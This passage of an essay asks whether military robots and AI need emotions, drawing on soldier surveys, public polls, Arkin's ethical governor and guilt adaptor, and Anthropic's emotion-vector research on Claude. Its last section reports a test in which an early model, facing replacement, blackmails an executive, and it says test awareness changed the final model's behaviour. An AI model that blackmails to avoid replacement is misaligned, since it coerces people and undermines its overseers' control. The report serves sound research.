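These figures are self-reported. Some troops who had kicked a civilian probably did not admit it, so the true share may be higher than 10%. The answers about reporting a comrade are predictions, and those who "did not agree" that they would report him may include some who were undecided. The definition of mistreatment leaves out killing, so the survey gives only indirect evidence about decisions to use deadly force.

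The link with anger does not show that anger caused the mistreatment. Bad officers might make their troops angry and also let them abuse civilians. Suppose that half of 1,000 soldiers have bad officers, and that 80% of the soldiers with bad officers are angry, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose also that 16% of those with bad officers mistreat civilians, compared with 4% of the others, whether or not they are angry.

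| Soldiers who mistreat civilians | Angry | Not angry |
|---|---|---|
| Bad officers | 64 of 400 | 16 of 100 |
| Good officers | 4 of 100 | 16 of 400 |
| All | 68 of 500 (13.6%) | 32 of 500 (6.4%) |

In this hypothetical army, 10% of soldiers mistreat civilians and angry soldiers are twice as likely to do so, figures similar to those from Iraq. But calming the angry soldiers would not protect anyone. In real wars, anger very probably causes some abuse, but nobody can tell from the survey how much.

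There may also be simpler remedies than robots. The Monitor linked the anger to long and repeated tours of duty, which an army can shorten. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* describes another response, adding more battlefield ethics to training. That might help the troops who had not known how to respond to an ethical situation. They may have lacked understanding, which removing their anger would not have given them.

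### Soldiers who held their fire

The findings Arkin lists cover harm soldiers did, but not the occasions when pity stopped them. Such occasions are hard to count because they leave no harm to record. The best-known accounts are in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which collects stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to shoot. Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath and disliked the idea of killing a naked man. George Orwell went to Spain to shoot fascists, but when one ran along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands, Orwell saw a fellow creature and did not fire. The law of war allows soldiers to attack such men, since they have not surrendered and are not wounded or sick.

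The stories show that sympathy can stop a soldier from killing but is unreliable. Graves handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the man. Orwell might have fired if the man had not been holding up his trousers, and he admitted that he was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench.

Historians dispute how common reluctance to kill is among soldiers. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that on average no more than 15% of American infantrymen had fired at the enemy in an engagement, and he thought that most people had a deep resistance to killing. Arkin repeats the figure without questioning it, but the historian Roger Spiller argued in 1988 that Marshall had probably invented it. Spiller found no sign in Marshall's surviving notebooks that he had collected such statistics, and an officer who had accompanied Marshall to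 many interviews did not remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the Second World War. He found little sign that their men were reluctant to fire, and some officers complained that their men fired too much.

Even an accurate figure for how many soldiers did not fire would be poor evidence of mercy. A soldier might not fire because he is terrified, cannot see a target or does not want to give away his position.

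The ICRC has studied why combatants break rules that most of them accept. In *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), Daniel Muñoz-Rojas and Jean-Jacques Frésard emphasised obedience to authority, conformity to the group, and moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that the rules do not apply to this enemy or this act. They also found that combatants who saw themselves as victims felt entitled to retaliate, which supports Arkin's worry about revenge. But obedience does not require strong emotion, and moral disengagement weakens feelings that would otherwise discourage violations. In a 2018 follow-up study, the ICRC concluded that restraint lasts longer when combatants have made the values behind the law their own.

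Arkin himself gives some evidence that too little feeling is dangerous. He cites writers on combat who think distance makes killing easier because the killer can pretend there are no people at the other end. He also lists a dozen reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, profit and the belief that it will help them win. He is right that current machines do not think in these ways, but a commander who does could send a machine that would feel no reluctance to kill.

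### Restraint without rage

In *AI, war and (in)humanity*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, the law lecturer Joanna Wilson (2025) argues that emotions are "indispensable" for effective and flexible moral reasoning. She grants that they can lead to revenge killings and to soldiers disobeying legitimate orders, but argues that they also produce empathy and caution, which check violence and help people notice nuances. She cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan's view that combatants should always feel "deep inhibitions" about attacking non-combatants, and thinks that algorithms can arguably never replicate these. She does not oppose all military AI, but wants it to support human decisions rather than replace them.

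Wilson gives no estimate of how often empathy prevents a killing or how often anger causes one, and good figures for either would be very hard to get. Her claim about algorithms also needs more support. The inhibitions McMahan describes are valuable mainly because they restrain soldiers, and a machine might have restraints that it doesn't feel.

An angry soldier behaves as if a farmer's life had lost value. Suppose he normally sets *L*, the penalty he assigns to killing a farmer, at 200, but lowers it to 50 after an ambush. Firing at the man by the road now scores 4 instead of −11, so he fires. A designer could give the drone some of a good soldier's restraint without his desire for revenge by letting events raise its *L*, e.g. after it had nearly hit a child, but never letting anything lower it. Arkin has designed software on a similar principle, with a variable called guilt that can only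 tighten the restrictions on a robot's weapons.

This would protect the farmer but not the man with the trousers, who was a lawful target. Orwell responded to something no rule required him to look for. A designer could program the drone to spare any enemy who poses no immediate threat, but many commanders would object that the same man will be back in his trench with a rifle the next day. Enemy fighters might also learn to look helpless.

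Anger can protect people too. In 1968, while American soldiers were massacring villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between them and a group of fleeing civilians. Furious at what he had seen, he told his crew to shoot the Americans if they fired on the civilians. An agent designed without anything that works like anger might not intervene like this. Arkin's milder proposal, that robots should report crimes, does not obviously require anger, but the robot would still have to recognise a crime committed by its own side.

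A machine could therefore probably have much of a human soldier's restraint without the rage, because a designer can choose which events change its values and in which direction. But the designer would have to know in advance which reactions were worth keeping, whereas human soldiers have all of them, including some that are useful only in situations nobody expected.

### Bigman and Gray's experiments

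Whatever a machine's restraint, most people do not want it to make such decisions. In 2018 the psychologists Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, reported nine studies of Americans and Canadians whom they had recruited online. In the first six, each participant read about either a human or a machine making a serious decision. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the decider was appropriate, should be the one to decide, and should not be forbidden from deciding. The average ratings were:

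| Study | Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| 2 | Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| 3 | Risky surgery, after which a child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| 4 | A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| 5 | The same strike, with either that result or a successful one | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| 6 | Risky surgery, after which a child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

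In the drone studies, a man who matches the description of a known terrorist is hiding in a crowded suburb of Baghdad, and either a colonel or a computer called CompNet decides to fire. Both make the same decision with the same result, so a better outcome cannot explain why participants preferred the colonel. They preferred him by about as much when the strike succeeded as when it failed. In one version, participants read that the colonel had a great capacity for compassion and that CompNet had none, but participants still preferred the colonel when Bigman and Gray left this out.

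Bigman and Gray suspected that people object to machines because they believe machines cannot fully think or feel. In Study 4, participants gave CompNet 2.63 out of 5 for thinking and 1.16 for feeling, compared with 3.62 and 3.28 for the colonel. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one difference is due to another, the belief that CompNet could not feel accounted for about two thirds of the gap in acceptance, and doubts about its thinking for about a sixth. But in the parole study, doubts about thinking mattered far more, and in Study 6 the belief about feeling had no significant effect.

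Mediation analysis relies on correlations, and a participant who already disliked CompNet might have given it low marks for everything. Study 8 was a more direct test. Some participants heard a medical computer describe itself in an expressive voice as able to experience emotions, while others heard a flat voice describe itself as having none. Participants rated the expressive computer higher for feeling, 1.95 compared with 1.14, but did not find it significantly more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suggest that people may have found it uncanny, but perhaps they didn't believe it, since 1.95 is still a low score. The result is discouraging for Coeckelbergh's proposal that robots should learn to appear emotional.

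People were more open to a machine when it advised a doctor or outperformed one. In Study 7, 4 of 100 people wanted the computer to decide about the surgery, 32 chose a doctor alone, and 64 chose a doctor with the computer's advice. In Study 9, 7% chose the computer when it and the doctor both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95%. This preference did not appear when separate groups each rated a single decider. An expert computer scored 2.63 and an average doctor 2.94, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Many people will apparently accept a machine without feelings if they can see that it does better than the human alternative.

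### Opinion polls and their wording

Most polls have found majorities against autonomous weapons, though the size of the majority depends on the question. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61% of respondents to an international Ipsos poll in December 2018 opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems, up from 56% in a similar poll in January 2017. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the 2018 poll.

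The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,200 American adults in March 2026. Of these, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems". Even supporters of autonomous weapons could agree with this, since they may want people to make some of the decisions. On the stricter question of whether AI weapons should ever choose for themselves "when to take a human life in war", 57% disagreed and 29% agreed, although some respondents may have been confused because the pollsters offered "agree" and "disagree" as answers to a yes-or-no question.

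Other polls give some idea of people's reasons. According to the think tank ITIF (2026), 75% of Americans say that AI is "not yet reliable enough" for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. The word "yet" limits this objection to current performance, so more reliable AI could resolve it. Better performance may not satisfy everyone, though. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than people, 81% still preferred a combination of AI and a human. In July 2026, YouGov found that 73% of Americans do not trust AI to make ethical decisions, while 11% do.

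Opinion also changes for reasons unrelated to what a machine can feel or understand. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% when the question supposed that other countries would develop them first.

In *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, 1,202 adults read arguments on both sides before answering. About 60% found convincing the argument that AI weapons would be more accurate than people and would probably reduce civilian casualties. Even so, 74% favoured working towards a treaty that would allow weapons to find and lock onto a target but require a human to decide whether to fire.

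Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries early in 2026 and found an even sharper contrast. In Britain, France and Germany, agreement that machines must never decide about "life and death without human control" averaged about 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet when the same people rated how appropriate it would be to use a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention", the average was 3.89 in Britain, 4.15 in Germany and 4.42 in France. This was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain.

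People may apply the principle less strictly to a system that defends them, or they may not notice that destroying enemy units means killing people. Jungherr and colleagues also found that acceptance of the system depended about four times as strongly on whether people thought AI was good for society as on whether they objected to lethal autonomy on principle. Many answers about autonomous weapons may therefore reflect people's general opinion of AI.

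### Why public opinion matters

These results are relevant to legitimacy, meaning whether people accept that a person or machine has the right to make a decision. A government that deploys weapons its citizens find unacceptable may lose their support for the war, and soldiers who distrust a drone may refuse to work near it. Public opinion may also have some legal weight. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the Martens clause, a provision in law-of-war treaties that appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience".

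Popular distrust does not show that a machine needs emotion to choose well. Bigman and Gray's participants rated CompNet lower than the colonel for an identical strike, so their ratings did not measure how well it had chosen. If the 73% who distrust AI's ethical decisions came to trust them, drones would still choose the same targets. The results give slightly more support to the claim that emotion is part of moral judgement itself, because they are some evidence of what ordinary people mean by the term. That evidence is mixed, since perceived feeling mattered a great deal in some of the studies and hardly at all in others.

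Most respondents were also not the people at risk. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey Ukraine or any other country in an active conflict zone, and the other polls from 2025 and 2026 covered only Americans. A farmer living beside a supply road might care more about how often a drone makes mistakes than about whether it can feel. He might also trust it even less than the respondents did.

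## Robots built with artificial guilt and bodily signals

### The ethical governor

Arkin has tried to build the kind of robot he argues for. With funding from the US Army, he and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote an ethical governor, which can stop a robot from firing, and an ethical adaptor, which takes weapons away from a robot after a strike does more damage than the software predicted. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe both in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*.

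The governor takes its name from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within a safe speed. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, so every lethal action has to pass through it. The rest of the software proposes a response, which Arkin and colleagues write as ρ (the Greek letter rho). For the drone above the supply road, ρ might be a missile launch at the man with the rifle. The governor compares ρ with a set of constraints, *C*, some of which are prohibitions and some obligations. It works in this order:

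1. It confirms that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that somebody has accepted responsibility for it, and that the attack serves a military need.
2. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot can move to get a better view.
3. It tests ρ against the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, an army's own orders about when to fire. A single violation rules out the attack.
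4. It looks for an obligation to attack, e.g. an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot holds its fire.
5. It estimates the collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and their property, and looks for a way to hit the target that does less.
6. If the remaining harm is acceptable given the target's importance, the robot fires.

If ρ fails any of these tests, the governor replaces it with the null response, ø, which means no lethal action. It also reports to the operator which constraint ρ would have broken.

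In the fifth step, the prototype searches for a weapon and a release position. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries every position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that violate a prohibition and keeps the one with the least collateral damage. If the damage is still too high, it tries a less effective weapon. A table sets the acceptable damage according to the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. It allows no collateral damage for a target rated 1, a low level for one rated 2, and a high level only for one rated 5. These figures are hypothetical, but they serve the same purpose as *L*, the penalty for killing a farmer in the earlier calculation.

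The governor also treats holding fire as always permissible. This avoids the problem Scheutz raised of a robot whose every option is forbidden. But if a drone guarding a patrol holds its fire while an ambusher approaches, soldiers may die, and the governor cannot count that as a wrong.

### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, a robot mission simulator. In one test, loosely based on a real event, an unmanned aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a zone where it has permission to attack. The underlying software generates a command to fire, but the governor blocks it because one of its rules prohibits attacks on cultural property, which here includes the cemetery.

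Many people would approve of this decision, but the governor reached it without representing the funeral. The prohibition applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. It would not protect the same mourners on the road to the cemetery, and it would protect soldiers setting up a mortar among the graves. The designers understood why attacking a funeral might be wrong, but they gave the robot a rule about location that happened to produce the right answer.

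In another test, the aircraft detects an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor finds a release position that spares both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. It accepts that position because the table allows limited civilian harm for a target of that importance. The search required no feeling and compared far more options than a frightened soldier could, whether or not the decision was right.

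### The ethical adaptor

After the robot has fired, the adaptor takes over and keeps a single number called guilt. Arkin and colleagues state that this number does not mean the robot experiences guilt as a person might.

After each strike, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. It covers civilian casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian property. The adaptor then compares this with the governor's estimate from before the strike. If *d* is the actual damage of some kind, *d̂* the expected damage and *t* a tolerance that the designer sets, guilt rises when

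*d* − *d̂* > *t*

With a tolerance of zero for civilian casualties, one more than expected is enough. Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel also raises guilt.

To decide how much guilt to add, the team adapted a psychological model that Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck published in 2003. The original gives the probability, *P*, that a person will feel guilty:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a*(β − θ)

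Here β is how strongly the situation tends to cause guilt, θ is the person's own threshold for guilt, and *a* is a weight for the situation. When β equals θ, the person has a 50% chance of feeling guilty. If *a* is 1 and β exceeds θ by 2, the chance is about 88%. The adaptor drops the probability and treats the right-hand side as an amount of guilt:

guilt = *a*(β − θ)

For the robot, β is a weighted total of the harm done plus a term for criticism from the operator. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the mission becomes more important.

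Designers sort the robot's weapons into classes by destructive power and give each class a guilt threshold, lowest for the most destructive class. When guilt passes a class's threshold, the weapons in that class stop working for the rest of the mission. At maximum guilt, every weapon stops working, but the robot can still carry out reconnaissance.

The robot's guilt cannot fall during a mission. An operator may be able to override the restriction by explicitly taking responsibility and submitting to an outside review. Otherwise, the robot stays disarmed until it returns and people review what happened. The adaptor has no equivalent of making amends, which often eases human guilt. This omission is probably sensible, because a drone should not regain the use of its weapons by sparing a few civilians.

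### The published simulation

In Arkin and colleagues' simulation, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two zones where it may attack. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun (a kind of automatic cannon). The maximum guilt is 100. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75.

The robot bombs an enemy unit in the first zone after predicting no harm to civilians or buildings. Ground forces then discover that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the robot detects serious damage to a civilian building nearby. The adaptor counts each prediction as wrong by one level of severity.

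| Kind of harm | Amount | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target justified | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Building damage beyond what the target justified | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | | | 77 |

The robot's guilt is therefore 0.75 × 77, or 57.75. This is above the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor switches them off. In the second zone the robot has to use its missiles and again causes more civilian casualties than it predicted. Guilt reaches 100 and all the weapons shut down, so this strike must have added at least 42.25. A programmer would have to handle the first row separately, because zero multiplied by infinity is undefined and standard computer arithmetic returns "not a number".

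Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily and do not recommend them for real missions. Even so, the adaptor's guilt is closer to a record of bad forecasts than to human guilt. Wrong predictions account for 56.25 of the 57.75 points, and the two deaths themselves account for only 1.5. If the governor had correctly predicted two deaths and allowed the strike anyway, the comparison of expected with actual damage would not have added any guilt. A person would normally feel worse about knowingly killing two bystanders than about killing them by accident.

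The factor *a* also allows more error in important missions. One can calculate how often the robot could repeat the first strike from the other two values the team chose for *a*.

| Importance of the mission | *a* | Guilt from one such strike | Strikes needed to disarm the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 2 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 3 |

An army might defend this as a policy of accepting more risk to civilians when more is at stake. It is harder to defend as a model of guilt, because higher stakes don't reduce the number of bystanders killed or make the robot's prediction more accurate.

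### What the simulations assume

Arkin's team tested neither component on an armed robot in the field. Arkin (2009) describes the guilt software as a "proof of concept" in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the US Army Research Office. At least fifteen years later, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, returned to the convoy between the hospital and the taxi, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. They propose to simulate many variations of this scenario and score how ready a weapon is to face them. A score of 0 would mean that the proposed use is illegal and 1 that it barely complies with the law, and a letter could be added for conduct that exceeds what the law requires. This would test a weapon much more broadly than a single scenario, but still only in simulation.

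The most important assumption is that the robot has already identified everyone correctly. Arkin and colleagues wrote that sufficiently accurate identification was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they expected machines to surpass people at it eventually. If a target surrenders, the governor requests that friendly forces take him prisoner, but another part of the robot has to recognise the surrender first.

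Suppose that the drone's perception system confidently mistakes the farmer for a fighter. The governor finds no violation and lets the drone fire. The drone then surveys the damage with the same perception system and counts one dead fighter and no dead civilians, so its guilt stays at zero and it does not restrict itself. In the published simulation, ground forces corrected the count, but a drone watching a remote road may have no friendly troops nearby. The adaptor is therefore worse at catching a mistake about who somebody is, which matters more to the farmer, than a mistake about the size of an explosion.

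It is also unclear what the word "guilt" adds. Many countries give drivers penalty points for offences and suspend their licences when they have too many. An engineer could describe the adaptor in the same way, as 37.5 points for underestimating civilian casualties by one level, 18.75 for underestimating damage to buildings, and suspension at 100, and the robot would behave identically. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) later used the same equation to calculate a robot's empathy in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, a paper on human-robot interaction. The equation evidently does not distinguish guilt from empathy.

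Even if guilt is defined by its causes and effects, as a defender could reasonably argue, the adaptor produces few of the effects. On that view, guilt makes a wrongdoer more careful. A robot with 57.75 points of guilt has lost some of its weapons, but it examines the next man on the road no more closely than it did with none, and it values his life no more highly. Restricting its weapons is at most a small part of emotion-like valuation, which would also change what the robot attends to.

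The adaptor could still save lives. In the team's hypothetical figures for the governor, one type of guided bomb endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, and a missile endangers them within 20 feet. Switching from the bomb to the missile reduces the dangerous area by a factor of 10,000. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot that can stop using its weapons after unexpected results is better than one that cannot. This is probably true, as long as the enemy cannot disarm the robot by faking civilian casualties.

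### Why engineers use moral emotions

If penalty points would be enough, modelling an emotion needs a justification. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin cites the view that emotional input is essential to rational behaviour and that a truly ethical machine may need emotions at some level, although he acknowledges that not everyone agrees. He chose guilt from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's list of moral emotions, which also includes anger, shame and compassion. Guilt has a practical advantage over shame because a guilty person condemns something he did, which he can avoid doing again, rather than condemning himself.

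Arkin and colleagues left out compassion because they found few models of it that a computer could run. They suggest that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war still shows compassion, since those laws protect civilians and the wounded. But the law allowed Orwell to shoot the man holding up his trousers, and compassion stopped him, so a robot that showed compassion only by obeying the law would have fired.

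In a survey that Arkin's team completed in 2007, 59% of respondents thought sympathy would be beneficial in a military robot and 49% thought the same of guilt, while 75% were against anger. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the figures don't represent the public.

### Machine guilt

The essay in The Gradient on punishing robots also argues more generally for something like guilt. Fixed rules are not enough for a robot that deals with people in war, because people are inventive and hard to predict. The robot must therefore learn, and it will learn about many of its mistakes from people's criticism. So it needs an internal state, which the essay calls "machine guilt", that responds to criticism by changing how the robot represents the world. The robot must represent that it has done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations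 must change how it later assesses its options, but it does not have to feel pain.

The adaptor has the first two parts but not the third. In the simulation, the robot underestimated civilian casualties, lost the use of its bombs, and then underestimated casualties again with its missiles. Its guilt did not improve its estimates. Arkin and colleagues had planned, but not built, a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions to the governor.

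The third part is also the hardest to build, because the robot has to work out what went wrong. The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. The Gradient's essay considers two explanations. The aircraft may have failed to perceive the surrender, or it may have perceived it and attacked anyway because other enemy soldiers had recently pretended to surrender and then killed the troops who stopped firing. In the first case the aircraft needs to get better at recognising a surrender, and in the second it needs to change what it does when it recognises one. It can't work out which change to make just from being told "You should not have done that", and the adaptor would respond to both mistakes by switching off the bombs.

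The argument shows that a useful robot needs a way to correct errors, but this may not require emotion. Ordinary machine learning already has the three parts of machine guilt, since a training score marks mistakes, penalises worse ones more heavily and drives changes to the network. The essay includes such a proposal, taken from Noah Goodall's work on self-driving cars. People would score outcomes in recordings and simulations as more or less moral, and a network would learn from the scores. For a weapon, the recordings would come from battlefields.

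If a drone learns before deployment, nobody dies from its first mistakes. But if learning then stops, the deployed drone has no machine guilt and may keep repeating an error. If learning continues, the drone may come to behave differently from the version commanders tested. An army could collect mistakes during missions and retrain the drone between them, with people checking each new version and bearing much of the guilt.

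### Artificial somatic markers

Other engineers have built artificial versions of Damasio's somatic markers. In *Damasio's somatic marker for social robotics*, Cominelli, Mazzei and colleagues (2015) gave an artificial agent a way to represent emotional states and let those states bias its decisions. They then had it play 100 trials of the gambling task that Bechara had used with patients. They concluded that the artificial marker worked efficiently and could be useful in social robots.

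The running averages in the earlier example already showed that a program can play this game well without a body. Reinforcement learning, the standard method by which programs learn from rewards, comes even closer to a somatic marker. In a simple version, the program stores a value, *Q*, for each deck. After each card it updates the value by a fraction of its surprise:

new *Q* = old *Q* + 0.2 × (result − old *Q*)

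The 0.2 is a learning rate that the programmer chooses, and it makes recent cards count more than older ones. If *Q* starts at 0 for deck B, eight cards that each win $100 raise it to about $83. A ninth card with a net result of −$1,150 then lowers it to about −$163. The program will now avoid deck B, rather like a person who has had a bad scare, as long as any other deck has a higher value. While it stays away, nothing can raise deck B's value again.

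This number does most of what a somatic marker is supposed to do. To find out whether an artificial marker adds anything, one would have to compare it with such a learner on the same cards. Scheutz, in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, recommends this kind of experiment, comparing emotional and unemotional designs on a range of tasks and measuring both how well each performs and the resources each needs to run. He expects emotional mechanisms to do better on some tasks and worse on others.

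Emotional mechanisms could have an advantage when an agent has to do more than choose between four decks. Scheutz points out that in people these mechanisms also direct attention, bring back relevant memories and interrupt other thoughts in an emergency. *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) proposes an agent that stores an emotional label with each event it remembers. When a new situation resembles an old one, the agent combines the old label with its current needs. It can then act without predicting the consequences of every option.

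Borotschnig contrasts such shortcuts with utility functions, which typically require an agent to evaluate expected outcomes. The contrast is fair for an agent that plans ahead, like the drone that calculated whether a second look was worth the delay. But the program with a *Q* for each deck doesn't predict anything either, since it only looks up four numbers and takes the highest. Larger learning systems also apply stored values to situations that resemble earlier ones, and some researchers have added emotional signals to them, for example to guide how an agent explores. The boundary between an artificial emotion and a learned value is therefore not very clear.

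Both methods can lead a robot to misjudge a new situation because it resembles a past one. Borotschnig notes that people often transfer feelings from past experiences to new situations without realising it. If an ambusher once hid behind a flock of goats, a drone that labelled the memory as dangerous might treat the next herder as a threat. The drone would need to know which resemblances matter, and it cannot learn that from the label.

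Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* that a robot's morality should be grounded in values that arise from its own body and develop as it interacts with others. A drone might learn in this way that damage and an empty battery are bad. It would be harder for it to learn that the farmer's death is bad, since his death does the drone no harm. In Blair's account of childhood, children connect harm to others with their own discomfort because they find another child's crying unpleasant. A designer would have to build a similar connection into the drone, and the drone's concern for others would depend mostly on that connection.

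### The affect dilemma

Scheutz thinks there are moral reasons both for and against giving machines emotions or, more broadly, affect, which includes moods and drives. If an elderly woman cries out in pain while a robot is helping her out of bed, the robot can finish the job without showing concern, but she may conclude that it doesn't care. People treat a blank face as an expression too. Since people cannot easily stop reacting to machines in this way, Scheutz argues that robots without affect will hurt them.

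If the robot only pretends to care, the woman may become attached to something that cannot care about her, and the robot or its makers could exploit her attachment. Arkin, who worked with Sony on its robot dog AIBO, also worries that artificial emotions encourage people to become attached to objects. If the robot has real affect, it may suffer or develop something like a mood disorder. Its emotions might also differ enough from the woman's that the two misunderstand each other.

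Scheutz considers real affect the lesser evil. It would help researchers test theories of human emotion, and it might let machines make good enough decisions when there is no time to calculate the best one. It might also help them act ethically in situations their designers did not foresee, where he expects the rules in Arkin's governor to be insufficient. He adds that sufficiently complex machines may develop emotional states whether or not anyone wants them to. Computers already enter states that nobody designed, such as thrashing, in which a machine spends so much time moving data in and out of memory that it gets little else done.

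His remaining reason is that a robot with real affect could return a person's attachment. He accepts that this would risk suffering in machines to reduce suffering in people. But the elderly woman would not obviously be better off, because she might have to worry about neglecting the robot.

Scheutz calls affect "neither necessary nor sufficient" for machines to make ethical decisions, because a machine could reach such decisions by reasoning alone and because some emotions lead to bad decisions. His case for affect therefore supports only trying it and measuring the results.

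Much of the dilemma concerns robots that live with people, and it applies less to the drone. The man on the road will not become attached to it or wonder whether it cares. Affect might still help the drone in an unforeseen case, but the drone might also suffer, or something like panic might interrupt it at the wrong moment. Arkin's adaptor largely avoids both risks because it is so simple. Hardly anyone would think that a running total of penalty points could suffer, and it can only make the robot less destructive. Its simplicity also makes it little help in an unforeseen case, because it does nothing until the robot has done harm or somebody has criticised it. A designer could make this artificial guilt more useful by letting it redirect the camera, recall earlier mistakes and interrupt an attack in progress. Each addition would make it more like human guilt and make it harder to be sure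 that the drone felt nothing.

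## Experiments on emotion-like states in language models

Researchers have found states inside language models that function in some ways like emotions, much as Scheutz thought might happen. Nobody wrote rules to produce these states, whereas Arkin's programmers wrote every rule that raised the robot's guilt or switched off its bombs. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken the states and watch what the model does, which nobody could do with Damasio's patients.

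### Finding an emotion concept inside a model

The most detailed study is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing. Desperate people make different choices from calm ones, so a model that keeps track of emotions will predict better. Developers then train the model to play an assistant. They cannot specify what the assistant should do in every situation, and Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

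As a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, its activations. To find the pattern for desperation, the team had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt desperate, and recorded its activations on them. They did the same for 170 other emotion words, which makes about 205,000 stories. They then calculated a vector for each emotion in three steps:

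1. They averaged the activations over all the stories about that emotion.
2. They subtracted the average across all 171 emotions, which left what was distinctive about this one.
3. They removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for desperation and (3, 3) for all the emotions. Without the third step, the "desperate" vector would be (5, 2) − (3, 3) = (2, −1). Researchers can measure how far the model's activations point in this direction at any point. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector, such as (1, −0.5), to the activations or subtracting it from them.

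The vectors respond to what a situation means and not only to emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, made the "terrified" vector much more active in the later stages of processing, although the user still claimed to feel great.

### Emotion vectors and preferences

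Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. They offered it 64 activities in pairs and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

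These correlations might only mean that the model associates pleasant activities with pleasant words. The team therefore steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised their Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with a rival would then win about 77% of their comparisons with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the vectors that correlated most strongly with preference also changed it most when added.

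The vectors therefore mark options as good or bad and change which ones the model picks, which is much of what emotion-like valuation means. However, the model only stated preferences between hypothetical activities, and the steering was strong, at half the average size of the activations. The team used much weaker steering to study conduct.

### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads that another system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early, unreleased version of the model because awareness of being tested kept the final version from blackmailing anyone. The "desperate" vector became more active as Alex considered its options with seven minutes left, and was generally more active in versions of the scenario that led to more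 blackmail.

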